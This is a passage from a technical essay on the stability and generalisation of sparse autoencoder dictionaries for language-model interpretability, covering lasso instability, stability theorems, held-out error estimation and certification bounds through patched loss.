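*Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008), by the same researchers, gives the construction for the lasso. It starts from a training set with lasso solution $w^*$ and an input $z^*$ on which the prediction $z^*\cdot w^*$ is as far from zero as the setting allows. It duplicates every column and adds one example, whose target is 0 and whose inputs are 0 in the first copy of the columns and $z^*$ in the second.

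With the added example in the sample, putting all the weight on the first copies is optimal, and the prediction for that example is 0. Without it, nothing distinguishes the copies, so putting all the weight on the second copies is also optimal, and the prediction for the added example is then $z^*\cdot w^*$. The change in loss equals the worst loss the lasso can have in the original setting, which has half as many columns. This number doesn't shrink as *m* grows, so the stability bound is useless.

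One weakness of the proof is that it depends on which of several tied solutions is chosen. Without the added example, the weights on the first copies are still optimal, and a solver that returned them would show no change. Making the columns slightly different breaks the tie. Suppose 999,999 examples have target 1 and inputs 1 and 1.0000001, and one more example has target 0 and inputs 0 and 1. The lasso minimises the average squared error plus 0.2 times the sum of the absolute weights. Without the last example, the unique solution is approximately (0, 0.9), because the second input is slightly larger and needs less weight. With the last example, it is approximately (0.89, 0.01). Adding this one example moves nearly all the weight to the first input and reduces the squared loss on that example from 0.81 to 0.0001.

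Ridge regression with the same penalty weight gives each column about 0.4545 in both cases, and the prediction for the last example changes by about a millionth. The squared penalty curves upwards in every direction, so moving the weights away from the optimum has a cost, and a single example contributes only 1/*m* of the average loss to set against it. Bousquet and Elisseeff derive

$$\beta\le\frac{\sigma^2\kappa^2}{2\lambda m},$$

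where σ is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the prediction, κ is the greatest length of an input and λ is the penalty weight. The L1 penalty, in contrast, is flat along the line from (0.9, 0) to (0, 0.9). Wibisono, Rosasco and Poggio (2009), in *Sufficient Conditions for Uniform Stability of Regularization Algorithms*, show that any penalty with enough curvature (strong convexity) on bounded sets gives uniform stability, so adding a small squared penalty to the lasso restores it.

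The effect also depends on how alike the columns are relative to *m*. With 100 million examples of the same kind, the lasso puts all the weight on the second column whether or not the last example is present. Xu and colleagues' theorem still holds, because uniform stability depends on the worst training set of each size, and that set can have more similar columns when *m* is larger. For a fixed distribution without exact duplicates, the instability may disappear as the sample grows.

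### From regression to dictionaries

Sparse coding contains a lasso problem, because finding the best L1-penalised code for an activation *x* is a regression with *x* as the target and the features as the columns. The rows of that regression are the *n* coordinates of a single activation. Removing a row therefore deletes a coordinate rather than one of the *m* training activations, so the theorem, read literally, doesn't apply to training a dictionary.

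The duplicated-column argument doesn't carry over to dictionaries either. In the regression, the added example had different values in the two copies, so its prediction depended on which copy had the weight. Two identical features in a dictionary have the same direction for every activation, so moving strength from one to the other doesn't change the reconstruction.

Dictionary training can nevertheless fail to be uniformly stable, for a different reason. Let *n* = 2 and *p* = 1, and let the sample consist of *q* + 1 copies of $e_1$ and *q* copies of $e_2$. For a feature (cos θ, sin θ), the total squared error under the best strengths is

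$$(q+1)\sin^2\theta+q\cos^2\theta=q+\sin^2\theta ,$$

so the best feature is $e_1$. Replacing one copy of $e_1$ by $e_2$ makes $e_2$ the best feature. The error on a new activation $e_2$ then drops from 1 to 0, the largest change possible, and this happens for every *q*. Sparsity isn't responsible, because the example has no penalty and principal component analysis would behave in the same way. The single feature has to go to one of two directions that are almost equally common.

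The generalisation gap is still small. If the source produces $e_1$ and $e_2$ equally often, either feature has an expected squared error of 1/2, while the training error is *q*/(2*q* + 1), so the gap is 1/(2*m*). Uniform stability is therefore sufficient for a small gap but not necessary, and its absence is no reason to expect a dictionary to do badly on new inputs. Bousquet and Elisseeff note that their method doesn't suit algorithms that only minimise the training error.

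A weaker property, hypothesis stability, averages the change in loss over random samples instead of taking the worst one. In the example, the chance of drawing an almost evenly split sample falls as 1/√*m*, so the average change is small for large *m*. The bound from hypothesis stability is much looser at high confidence because, for a failure probability δ, it contains a factor of 1/√δ where the bound from uniform stability has √ln(1/δ).

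### Error, code and dictionary

Let *D* and *D′* be dictionaries learned from two samples that differ in one example. The error is stable if, for any new activation $x$ with reconstruction $\hat x$, $\|x-\hat x\|$ is nearly the same under both dictionaries. The code is stable if the feature strengths are nearly the same once the features are put in matching order. The dictionary is stable if each feature of *D* is close to a feature of *D′*.

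When the loss is reconstruction error, uniform stability limits only how much the error can change when one training example changes. A stable dictionary implies a stable error if the code is the best one within a cap λ, and the covering argument relied on this. A stable error does not imply a stable dictionary, because two dictionaries can both reconstruct the data exactly and have no feature in common, as in the earlier example. The code can change abruptly even when both the error and the dictionary are stable.

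For an example, consider a TopK SAE with *k* = 1, no offsets, and encoder rows equal to the features. Let

$$x=(1,\,0.5,\,0),\qquad d_1=(1,\,0,\,0),\qquad d_2=(0.99,\,0,\,0.141).$$

The features $d_1$ and $d_2$ have a cosine similarity of 0.99. Their pre-activations, the values from which TopK selects, are $d_1\cdot x=1.00$ and $d_2\cdot x=0.99$. The SAE keeps $d_1$ and reconstructs $x$ as (1, 0, 0), with an error of 0.500.

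Suppose replacing one training example moves the second feature by about 0.022, to (0.99, 0.022, 0.139). Its pre-activation rises to 1.001, so TopK keeps it instead of $d_1$. The table shows how much each quantity changes.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second feature | (0.99, 0, 0.141) | (0.99, 0.022, 0.139) | 0.022 |
| Code | (1.00, 0) | (0, 1.001) | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction | (1, 0, 0) | (0.991, 0.022, 0.139) | 0.14 |
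| Error | 0.500 | 0.498 | 0.002 |

The switch would not show up in any measurement of error, but an auditor who had labelled the first feature "deception" would see its strength drop from 1 to 0 on the same activation. A ReLU encoder with the same rows would keep both features active, and the second feature's strength would rise by only 0.011.

Statisticians who select variables for regression face a similar problem with correlated inputs. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) treats such variables as substitutes that yield equivalent models, and proposes judging stability by the subspaces that the selected variables span. By that standard, little has changed in the example, because $d_1$ and $d_2$ span nearly the same line. This is reasonable if the two features mean the same thing, but not if one is active on lies and the other on fiction, because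 the auditor then cares about the small difference between their directions.

### A margin that keeps the code stable

The code must be stable when a second model takes it as input. Mehta and Gray (2012) study this case in *On the Sample Complexity of Predictive Sparse Coding*. They learn a dictionary together with a linear model that predicts a label from the code. They write *d* for the dimension, *k* for the number of features and *s* for the number of active features, which are *n*, *p* and *k* here.

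Their encoder solves the lasso problem for each activation, with λ as the weight of the L1 penalty. In the best code, with the squared error halved, every active feature has an inner product of exactly λ or −λ with the remainder *x* − *Dz*. For an inactive feature, the inner product lies between these values. The closer it is to either end, the less it takes to activate the feature. Mehta and Gray say that the code has a margin of τ if at least *p* − *k* inactive features satisfy

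$$|\langle d_j,\,x-Dz\rangle|<\lambda-\tau .$$

They also need any *k* features to be well separated. Let ν be a lower limit, for both dictionaries, on the squared smallest singular value of any *k* columns. It is zero when some *k* features are linearly dependent, and two features with cosine *c* alone give 1 − |*c*|. If *D* and *D̃* differ by at most ε (in operator norm, the most by which their difference can stretch a unit vector), the codes *z* and *z̃* of the same activation satisfy

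$$\|z-\tilde z\|_2\le\frac{3\varepsilon\sqrt k}{\lambda\nu}\qquad\text{provided that}\qquad\varepsilon\le\frac{\tau^2\lambda}{43}.$$

Most of the proof shows that the features outside the chosen *k* stay inactive. Mehta and Gray use the fact that similar dictionaries have similar optimal objectives to derive that the two reconstructions have similar lengths, and then that the reconstructions are close. The remainders are therefore also close, and the inactive features' inner products with them stay below λ. Neither code then uses any feature outside the chosen *k*, and the separation ν limits how much the strengths of those *k* features can change.

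Nearly parallel features make one of the two conditions hard to meet. Suppose $d_1$ is active, $d_2$ is not, and their cosine is 0.99. Their inner products with a remainder of length 0.5 differ by at most 0.07, so the margin is at most 0.07 if $d_2$ counts as one of the *p* − *k* inactive features. With λ = 0.2, the theorem covers only dictionary changes of up to about 0.00002. Counting $d_2$ among the *k* features avoids this limit, but makes ν at most 0.01, which multiplies the bound on the code by at least 100.

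For the predictor's loss, let *b* be its maximum, *L* the fastest rate at which it changes with the prediction, and *r* the greatest length of the predictor's weight vector. Let τ now be the smallest margin on the training sample. If every training code has at most *k* active features and *m* > 387/(τ²λ), Mehta and Gray bound the gap, up to constants and very slowly growing factors, by

$$b\sqrt{\frac{np\ln m+t}{m}}+\frac{b\,np}{m}\ln\frac{1}{\tau^2\lambda}+\frac{L\,r\sqrt k}{m\,\lambda\,\nu}.$$

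The first term scales like the uniform bounds on reconstruction error. The other two are needed because the code must be stable, and they shrink faster, as 1/*m*. Mehta and Gray point out that bounds on reconstruction error don't need these two terms, because the error depends only on the length of the remainder, which is stable without a margin or any separation between features.

The condition on *m* can be harder to meet than it appears from the bound. For λ = 0.2, it requires about 19 million examples with a margin of 0.01 and 1.9 billion with a margin of 0.001. One nearly tied activation in a large sample is enough to make the margin that small. Mehta and Gray suggest counting a few more features as active, which they report usually gives a usable margin on real data.

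The margin must hold on new activations as well as on the training sample. Their proof limits how many activations in a second sample of size *m* can keep less than a third of the margin. For the smaller dictionary of the previous section (*n* = 768, *p* = 16,384) with λ = 0.2, a margin of 0.01 and a billion activations, the limit is about 237 million, assuming natural logarithms, so the guarantee could be missing for almost a quarter of new activations. Their other bound, which doesn't depend on *n*, grows as *p*√(*k*/*m*), which is already 4.1 for this dictionary with *k* = 64, before constants are included.

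A TopK encoder, which doesn't solve a lasso problem, has a simpler margin that serves the same purpose. If each encoder row moves by at most ε and the offsets stay fixed, each pre-activation moves by at most ε‖*x*‖. TopK therefore keeps the same features whenever the *k*-th and (*k* + 1)-th largest pre-activations differ by more than 2ε‖*x*‖. In the example above, the difference was 0.01, so the same features were guaranteed only if each row moved by less than about 0.0045. Researchers can measure this difference for every activation and be cautious about codes where it is small.

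### Stability of gradient training

The results so far concern exact solutions or rely on an assumption about how far the dictionary has moved. SAE training takes many small steps, each of which reduces the loss on a few activations. It does not find an exact optimum, and its outcome depends on random choices. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, prove stability for stochastic gradient descent, the basic form of this method. In their definition, β limits how much the loss, averaged over the algorithm's random choices, can change when one training example is replaced. The average generalisation gap is then at most β.

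They assume a loss between 0 and 1 that changes at a rate of at most *L* as the weights move, and whose gradient changes at a rate of at most *H* (their β). The step size at step *t* must be at most *c*/*t*. With *q* = *Hc*, training for *T* steps has uniform stability

$$\beta\le\frac{1+1/q}{m-1}\,(2cL^2)^{\frac{1}{q+1}}\,T^{\frac{q}{q+1}} .$$

The loss need not be convex, so the bound allows for the many local optima of neural networks. The proof follows two runs that make the same random choices on the two samples. They are identical until the differing example comes up, and the chance that this happens within the first $t_0$ steps is at most $t_0/m$. After that, a step on a shared example can multiply the distance between the two sets of weights by at most 1 + *Hc*/*t*. A step on the differing example, which has probability 1/*m*, can add at most 2*cL*/*t*. By the time the runs separate,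 the steps have usually become small. Adding up the growth gives

$$\beta\le\frac{t_0}{m}+\frac{2L^2}{H(m-1)}\left(\frac{T}{t_0}\right)^{q},$$

and a suitable choice of $t_0$ gives the bound above.

The usefulness of this bound depends heavily on *q*. For one pass over a billion examples (*T* = *m*) with 2*cL*² = 1, the bound on the average gap is 0.00006 for *q* = 1, 0.17 for *q* = 10 and 0.82 for *q* = 100. A constant step size α satisfies the assumption only if *c* is at least α*T*. With α = 0.0001 and *H* = 2, a billion steps make *q* equal to 200,000, and the bound is about 1.

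A stronger bound applies if a researcher freezes the encoder and trains only the decoder, because the squared error is then a convex function of the features. Hardt and colleagues' bound for convex losses is 2*L*²/*m* times the sum of the step sizes. If the error and the code both have length at most 1 throughout training, *L* is 2, and one pass with a constant step size of 0.0001 has an average gap of at most 0.0008, regardless of the number of features.

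Full SAE training violates the assumptions in several ways. The gradient of a ReLU encoder jumps where a feature switches on, so no finite *H* exists. With TopK and JumpReLU, the loss itself can jump, so no finite *L* exists either. Researchers also usually train SAEs with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight, and the proof doesn't cover this. Hardt and colleagues show that clipping large gradients lowers *L* and that weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, offsets part of *H*, but neither method removes the jumps.

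Where the assumptions hold, the proof limits the distance between the weights of the two runs as well as the difference in their error. The dictionary would therefore barely change if a researcher replaced one activation and kept the initial weights and the order of the examples. This doesn't extend to a new corpus, because replacing all *m* examples one at a time adds up *m* small changes, and even if each is of order 1/*m*, their sum need not be small.

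Uniform stability also doesn't guarantee that a new seed will give a similar dictionary. If a procedure used only the seed to choose between the two exact dictionaries of the first section, it would be perfectly uniformly stable, with β = 0, but two runs with independent seeds would share no features half the time.

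## Measuring reconstruction error on held-out inputs

The theorems in the last two sections bound the error on new inputs using the dictionary's size or the training procedure, but for large SAEs they give loose bounds or none. Researchers can measure this error directly on held-out activations. The arithmetic is easy, and most mistakes come from overestimating how new the inputs are or how independent they are of each other.

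### From corpus to document averages

The researcher splits the corpus into training and held-out sets by document. A language model computes each activation from all the tokens so far, so activations from the same document reflect the same names, topic and style. If the researcher splits individual tokens at random, nearly every held-out token has neighbours in the training set, and low error on those held-out tokens is weak evidence that the dictionary will reconstruct activations from new documents well.

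If a share *q* of the held-out documents also occurs in the training part, the error on those documents is the training error, and the measured gap between held-out and training error is only 1 − *q* times the true gap. The researcher therefore removes held-out documents that match a training document or share long passages with one, and keeps a single copy of any text that recurs within the held-out part. Drawing the evaluation text with a new seed is not enough by itself, because two random draws from one corpus can overlap. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) drew the 500 sequences for evaluating their SAEs this way in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*.

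Next, the researcher freezes everything that affects the reconstruction: the encoder, the decoder, the thresholds and any constants that centre or rescale the activations. A BatchTopK SAE must use its fixed threshold here, because otherwise a token's error depends on which other tokens are in its batch.

The researcher also chooses the error measure before seeing any results. A convenient measure is the squared error divided by the squared length of the activation, with values above 1 counted as 1. A reconstruction of zero scores 1, so the clipping affects only tokens on which the SAE does worse than returning zero. Dividing by each activation's own squared length keeps a few long activations from dominating the average. Braun and colleagues found activations with a length of about 3,000 at the first position of GPT-2 Small's input. If the activations at the other 1,023 positions of a sequence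 each had length 100, the first would contribute almost as much to the total squared length as all the others together.

Finally, the researcher averages the error within each document and computes the interval from those averages. This gives short and long documents equal weight. A researcher who wants the error per token should instead divide the total error by the total number of tokens and use the bootstrap described below.

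### Why a frozen dictionary needs no uniform bound

Once the dictionary is frozen, its average errors on *N* independent held-out documents are *N* independent numbers, and their expectation is the quantity of interest. With errors between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality applies directly. At 95% confidence, the measured average is within

$$u=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2N}}$$

of the expected error. The dimension, the number of features and the number of active features don't appear, because the held-out sample, unlike the training sample, had no influence on which dictionary training returned.

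That stops being true when the researcher uses the held-out data for tuning. *Concepts from Representations* (2026), which trains SAEs on image representations, describes a typical search over five learning rates and five sparsity weights, guided by reconstruction error on validation data. The lowest of the 25 validation errors is too low on average, because it is selected partly by chance. Measuring the error on a third set of documents that plays no part in the search avoids this bias. If there is no third set, the researcher can use the union bound, which replaces 2 with 2 × 25 in the logarithm and widens the interval for 977 documents from 0.043 to 0.059. This increase is small compared with that from the uniform bound because the search covers only 25 dictionaries, but the wider interval is valid only if the researcher fixed the 25 settings before looking at the validation data.

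### How much information a million tokens contain

For a million independent tokens, the half-width *u* is about 0.0014. If the tokens come from 977 documents of 1,024 tokens each and only the documents are independent, *N* is 977 and the half-width is about 0.043, 32 times as wide.

The truth usually lies between these values, and it depends on how similar the errors within a document are. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of two tokens from the same document, σ² the variance of the error over all tokens, and *L* the number of tokens per document. The variance of a document's average error combines *L* variances with *L*(*L* − 1) covariances of size ρσ²:

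$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{document average})=\frac{\sigma^2}{L}\big(1+(L-1)\rho\big).$$

The *NL* tokens therefore determine the overall average as precisely as

$$\frac{NL}{1+(L-1)\rho}$$

independent tokens would. This is the effective sample size. The table gives it for the 977 documents, together with two half-widths at 95%. One comes from Hoeffding's formula with the effective sample size in place of *N*. The other uses the normal approximation and assumes that the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1.

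| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size | Hoeffding | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,448 | 0.0014 | 0.0002 |
| 0.01 | 89,087 | 0.0046 | 0.0007 |
| 0.05 | 19,184 | 0.0098 | 0.0014 |
| 0.1 | 9,685 | 0.014 | 0.0020 |
| 0.5 | 1,952 | 0.031 | 0.0044 |
| 1 | 977 | 0.043 | 0.0063 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 reduces the effective sample size by more than nine tenths, because each token is correlated with 1,023 others. The Hoeffding values between the extremes are only a guide, because the inequality requires independence. For dependent tokens, the guaranteed half-width is the one for whole documents, 0.043.

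A researcher can estimate the effective sample size by comparing the spread of the document-average errors with the spread of the token errors. If the standard deviation is 0.1 across tokens and 0.02 across document averages, the variance of an average is about 41 times what independent tokens would give, so the million tokens give about the same precision as 24,000 independent ones.

Adding documents therefore helps much more than lengthening excerpts. Reading 64 tokens from each of 15,632 documents uses the same number of tokens as before but reduces the guaranteed half-width from 0.043 to 0.011. However, short excerpts contain only early positions. Researchers at Google found that SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily, so such a test can make a dictionary look better than it is on long texts.

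### Narrower intervals

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which half of the documents have error 0 and half have error 1. Document averages normally vary far less. The empirical Bernstein bound takes advantage of this by using the sample variance *V* of the document averages. In a form that Maurer and Pontil proved in 2009, its half-width at 95% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln 80}{N}}+\frac{7\ln 80}{3(N-1)} .$$

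For 977 documents with a standard deviation of 0.02, the half-width is 0.0019 + 0.0105, or about 0.012, compared with 0.043 from Hoeffding's bound, and the guarantee is just as strict. The second term is needed because the variance isn't known in advance. It doesn't depend on the variance, and below about 60 documents it alone exceeds Hoeffding's half-width.

The normal approximation gives 0.0013 for the same documents, ten times smaller again, but it is only approximately valid. So is the bootstrap, but it also works for quantities that aren't simple averages or have no upper limit, such as explained variance, a median or the relative rise in patched loss. The researcher draws 977 documents from the 977 with replacement, recomputes the result, repeats this a few thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The researcher must resample whole documents,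 because resampling tokens would treat them as independent.

All of these intervals describe one frozen dictionary. None of them covers the variation between training runs, which requires more than one run.

### Rare failures

Suppose that one token in 10,000 has an error of 1 and all others have an error of 0.2. The mean is then 0.20008, and every interval in the table above is too wide to distinguish it from 0.2. The researcher should therefore report high percentiles of the error and the share of tokens whose error exceeds a chosen limit, as well as the mean. This share is an average of zeros and ones, so the same bounds apply to it.

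The bootstrap does not work here when the sample contains no failures, because every resample also contains none and the interval shrinks to zero. An exact calculation is easy in that case and shows that if none of 977 independent documents contains a failure, then with 95% confidence at most 0.3% of all documents do.

A behaviour that appears in one of 100,000 tokens turns up about ten times in a million tokens. With ten independent cases, Hoeffding's half-width is 0.43, which is nearly useless. A half-width of 0.05 takes 738 documents that contain the behaviour. An auditor can usually find these more quickly by searching the held-out corpus for them than by enlarging a random sample. The auditor should also fix the list of slices (for instance by position, by source or by rare behaviour) in advance, because with enough slices some will look bad by chance.

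### When the training error is too low

The gap between training and held-out error depends mainly on how many activations each feature is learned from. A simplified case shows why. Let each activation be one of *p* directions plus noise with an expected squared length of *v*, and let training estimate each direction as the average of the *r* activations that contain it. This average absorbs a little of their noise. The expected squared error is then

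$$v\Big(1-\frac1r\Big)\ \text{on those activations},\qquad v\Big(1+\frac1r\Big)\ \text{on a new one}.$$

For a direction that occurs twice in the training sample, the error on a new activation is three times the training error. For one that occurs 1,000 times, the difference is 0.2%. Averaged over the *m* training activations, the gap is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{p}\frac{r_j}{m}\cdot\frac{2v}{r_j}=\frac{2vp}{m},$$

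where $r_j$ is the number of activations that contain direction *j*. It exceeds a tenth of the noise only if the sample has fewer than 20 activations per feature. Rare features can thus be badly overfitted while the mean shows nothing, which is another reason to look at slices. Real SAEs also fit an encoder and choose which features to use for each activation, which probably makes their gap larger than this calculation suggests.

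Language-model SAEs are usually trained on far more than 20 activations per feature. Braun and colleagues trained 46,080 features on 400,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or almost 9,000 activations per feature, for which the formula gives a gap of 0.02% of the noise. They report that 50,000 sequences were clearly too few for a standard SAE. That is still about 1,100 activations per feature, so the problem was probably that training stopped too early, not that the SAE had memorised its sample.

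Repeated passes over the training data carry more risk. In a single pass, the loss on each new batch, computed before the SAE learns from it, is a held-out measurement, provided that earlier batches contained no tokens from the same documents. Shuffling tokens across documents breaks this condition, and it never holds after the first pass. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes one to three passes over 5 to 50 million activations. Work on images, where data are scarcer, uses many more passes, with 200 in *Concepts from Representations* and 100 in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

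Training for many passes doesn't always produce a large gap in explained variance between training and test data. The aircraft SAE, which has 8,192 features for 768-dimensional activations, explains 99.78% of the variance on test images after 100 passes. Explained variance on the training sample can't exceed 100%, so the gap is at most 0.22 percentage points. However, a score this high is impressive only if few features were active, because reconstruction is easy without a tight limit on the code.

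To measure the generalisation gap, the researcher runs the frozen SAE on a random sample of training documents and on the held-out documents, then compares the average reconstruction errors. If the held-out error is clearly higher, training on more data or making fewer passes over it should help. If both errors are high and nearly equal, the dictionary has a problem other than overfitting.

### Error that more data and features do not remove

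Braun and colleagues doubled the training data of a standard SAE to 800,000 sequences and, separately, widened the SAE from 46,080 to 76,800 features. Neither change noticeably improved the trade-off between the number of active features and the damage to the model's predictions. Gao and colleagues fitted the error of their SAEs as a function of width, and the best fit was a power law plus a constant, which is the error that would remain in an infinitely wide dictionary.

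Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined what this remaining error consists of. They used published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and fitted the matrix *B* that best predicts the error vector from the activation:

$$x-\hat{x}=Bx+r(x).$$

The part *Bx* is the linear error, and the remainder *r*(*x*) is the nonlinear error. The linear part explained 15% to 72% of the variance of the error vector, depending on the SAE. A linear function of the activation predicted the squared length of the error even better, explaining 70% to 95% of its variance in most cases.

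As dictionaries became wider at a fixed number of active features, the linear error shrank. In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant across several orders of magnitude of width. Engels and colleagues infer that wider dictionaries learn features from the linear part, and that the nonlinear part mostly doesn't consist of features not yet learned. As evidence, they trained a new SAE on each part, which left 59% of the variance unexplained for the nonlinear error and 54% for the linear error. The nonlinear error was harder to reconstruct, as expected, but the difference is too small to show that the two parts differ in kind.

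A weak encoder is not the main cause of the unexplained variance. Engels and colleagues kept the decoder and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, which builds a code for each activation step by step, using as many features as the SAE had. This reduced the unexplained variance by only 3 to 5%, and the nonlinear part hardly changed. The uniform bound concerns the best possible codes rather than the encoder's, but the difference in error between them appears to be small for these SAEs, though gradient pursuit doesn't always find the best code.

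Larger SAEs also have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted most of the variation in a larger SAE's error. A researcher can therefore find many of the tokens that a large SAE will reconstruct poorly by first training a small one, which takes less compute.

One weakness of the study is that Engels and colleagues assigned tokens to the regression's training and test sets at random. The 247,000 activations came from only 300 text excerpts, so almost every excerpt contributed to both sets, and tokens from the same excerpt are not independent. The regression may therefore predict errors somewhat less well in an unseen document than in the test set. Engels and colleagues argue that 150,000 training examples prevent overfitting because the activations have fewer than 5,000 dimensions, but this does not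 account for the dependence between tokens. The finding that nonlinear error stays constant across SAE widths is less affected, because every SAE went through the same procedure.

### High explained variance and a damaged model

An SAE can have low reconstruction error on held-out text by one measure and still disrupt the network when its reconstructions replace the original activations. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log, reports an example from the open language model Pythia-410M. A TopK SAE with *k* = 8 at the middle layer explained 96.1% of the variance on held-out text. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's loss by 76.5%, with a bootstrap range of 62% to 95% over 200 sequences.

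The explained variance is high because the total variance is large. The squared error per token was 161, and the variance was 4,131. In the smaller Pythia-70M, an SAE of the same kind had a lower squared error of 44 but explained only 80.7% of the variance, because the total was 227.

Most of the variance in the larger model lies along a single direction. Let $s_i$ be the share of the variance along the *i*-th principal direction. The log gives the participation ratio, $1/\sum_i s_i^2$, which is 1 if one direction has all the variance and *n* if all *n* directions have equal shares. At this layer it is 1.18. The squared shares sum to 0.85, so the largest share must be between 0.85 and 0.92. A dictionary that reconstructed only this direction would explain 85% to 92% of the variance. If the SAE reconstructs this direction perfectly, the 3.9% of variance it fails to explain is between a quarter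 and a half of the variance in all other directions.

The loss depends on those other directions too. For a small error $\delta=\hat{x}-x$, the change in loss is approximately

$$g\cdot\delta,$$

where *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. An error along a direction with little variance barely affects the explained variance, but it can do considerable harm if *g* is large there.

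Undertraining accounts for part of the damage. The SAE was trained on only 10 million tokens, and in a repeat of the experiment, 88% of its features were never active on the evaluation text. With *k* = 32, training on 100 million tokens instead of 10 million reduced the rise in loss for the larger model from 29% to 8%. For the smaller model with *k* = 8, five times as much training halved the rise, from 66% to 33%. Explained variance showed little of this improvement, increasing only from 0.81 to 0.86.

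Braun and colleagues trained end-to-end SAEs to preserve the model's output distribution, with no penalty for errors in the activation. With the same number of active features, these SAEs increased loss by less than 45% as much as standard SAEs did, although they reconstructed the activations much worse. Reconstruction error and patched loss therefore can't replace each other. Low patched loss doesn't guarantee that the model still computes its output in the same way, so Braun and colleagues added a term for later layers' activations to their training loss.

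### Certifying a language model through its SAE

Two papers by Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal use patched loss to bound the expected loss of a frozen language model through its SAE reconstruction. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) gives the simpler bound.

On separate calibration text, they collect the pool of all features that are active at least once. They then measure three quantities on *N* held-out sequences of 32 tokens: the patched loss $\hat R_G$ when the SAE may use only features from the pool, the average absolute difference $\hat\varepsilon$ between the patched and the original loss, and the share $\hat\eta$ of sequences that call for a feature outside the pool. To keep the loss bounded, they mix the model's predictions half and half with a uniform guess over the vocabulary. The loss then varies within a range of width Δ, about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B. With probability at least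 1 − δ, the model's expected loss *R* satisfies

$$R\le\hat R_G+\hat\varepsilon+\Delta\,(\hat\eta+2u_3+u_6),\qquad\text{where } u_c=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(c/\delta)}{2N}} .$$

The original loss exceeds the patched loss by at most their absolute difference, which gives the second term. Restricting the SAE to the pool changes the loss only on the sequences counted by $\hat\eta$, and by at most Δ. The terms $u_3$ and $u_6$ come from applying Hoeffding's inequality to the three measurements.

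The earlier paper adds a penalty so that the bound holds for every pool of the same size. The penalty grows with what the paper calls the Sparse Semantic Dimension, *P* ln(*ep*/*P*), which is an upper limit on the logarithm of the number of pools of *P* features. The table gives the terms in bits per token. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal obtained the GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B values in the earlier paper, using 70,000 sequences. The Llama values come from the later paper, which used 10,000 sequences.

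| Term | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2B | Llama-3-8B, layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched loss | 7.35 | 6.39 | 6.206 |
| Absolute change in loss | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.915 |
| Features outside the pool | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.049 |
| Penalty for the choice of pool | 6.96 | 6.49 | none |
| Other sampling terms | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.749 |
| Bound | 14.86 | 13.60 | 7.919 |
| Loss of a uniform guess | 15.62 | 17.97 | 16.969 |

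The penalty makes up nearly half of the earlier bounds, and most of it comes from a crude count. Gemma's pool contained 15,985 of 16,384 features, so choosing them is the same as choosing the 399 to leave out. The logarithm of the number of ways to do this is about 1,870, compared with about 16,400 for the Sparse Semantic Dimension. The exact count, which the later paper uses, would reduce the penalty from 6.49 bits to about 2.2.

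The exact count also undermines the idea that sparsity makes the bound tight. The number of possible pools is greatest when the pool contains half of the dictionary and falls to one when it contains everything. In Llama-3-8B, the pool for layer 4 has 56% of the features and a log-count of 90,050, while the pool for layer 30 has 99.7% and a log-count of 2,549. The penalty is thus smallest where the calibration text used almost the whole dictionary. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that the penalty isn't needed when separate calibration text has already fixed the pool.

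Bounding the language model's loss through the SAE gives a weaker guarantee than bounding it directly. On the same 10,000 sequences, the bound through the SAE is 7.92 bits, while applying Hoeffding's inequality to the frozen Llama model's own loss gives 5.50 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal intend their bound as a test of the SAE, and the SAE passes if the bound is lower than the loss of a uniform guess.

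This test is lenient. If patching raises the loss by ε, the bound includes that rise twice, once in the patched loss and once as an added term. With unlimited data and a complete pool, the bound is therefore roughly the original loss plus 2ε. For Llama-3-8B, the original loss is 5.29 bits and the loss from uniform guessing is 16.97 bits, so an SAE can pass even if it raises the loss by up to 5.8 bits, half of the model's advantage over guessing.

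| Patched layer | Patched loss | Same top prediction as the original | Bound with unlimited data | Sequences needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.72 | 0.8% | 26.29 | never passes |
| 16 | 10.72 | 18% | 17.05 | never passes |
| 20 | 8.73 | 36% | 12.52 | 450,000 |
| 28 | 7.84 | 50% | 10.55 | 90,000 |
| 30 | 6.21 | 67% | 7.17 | 10,000 |

The last column includes the penalty for the choice of pool. Without that penalty, layer 20 would pass with about 300 sequences, based on the measured values, even though patching at that layer preserves the original model's most likely next token only about a third of the time.

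Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal followed the effect of the patch through the later layers and found that results were poor at early layers because the reconstruction was worse and the rest of the network amplified the error more. In GPT-2 Small, the layer made little difference. Some of the damage in Llama may come from the test itself, which allowed 64 active features in SAEs designed for 192. At layer 30, allowing 128 reduced the number of sequences needed to pass from about 5,000 to about 1,000.

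To assess how well an SAE preserves a model's predictions, a researcher can bound the change in loss directly. For layer 30, the measured absolute change is 0.915 bits per token, and Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of 0.208 bits for 10,000 independent sequences. With 95% confidence, patching therefore changes the loss on a sequence by at most 1.12 bits per token on average, about a fifth of the original loss.

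## Testing a dictionary on a different kind of input

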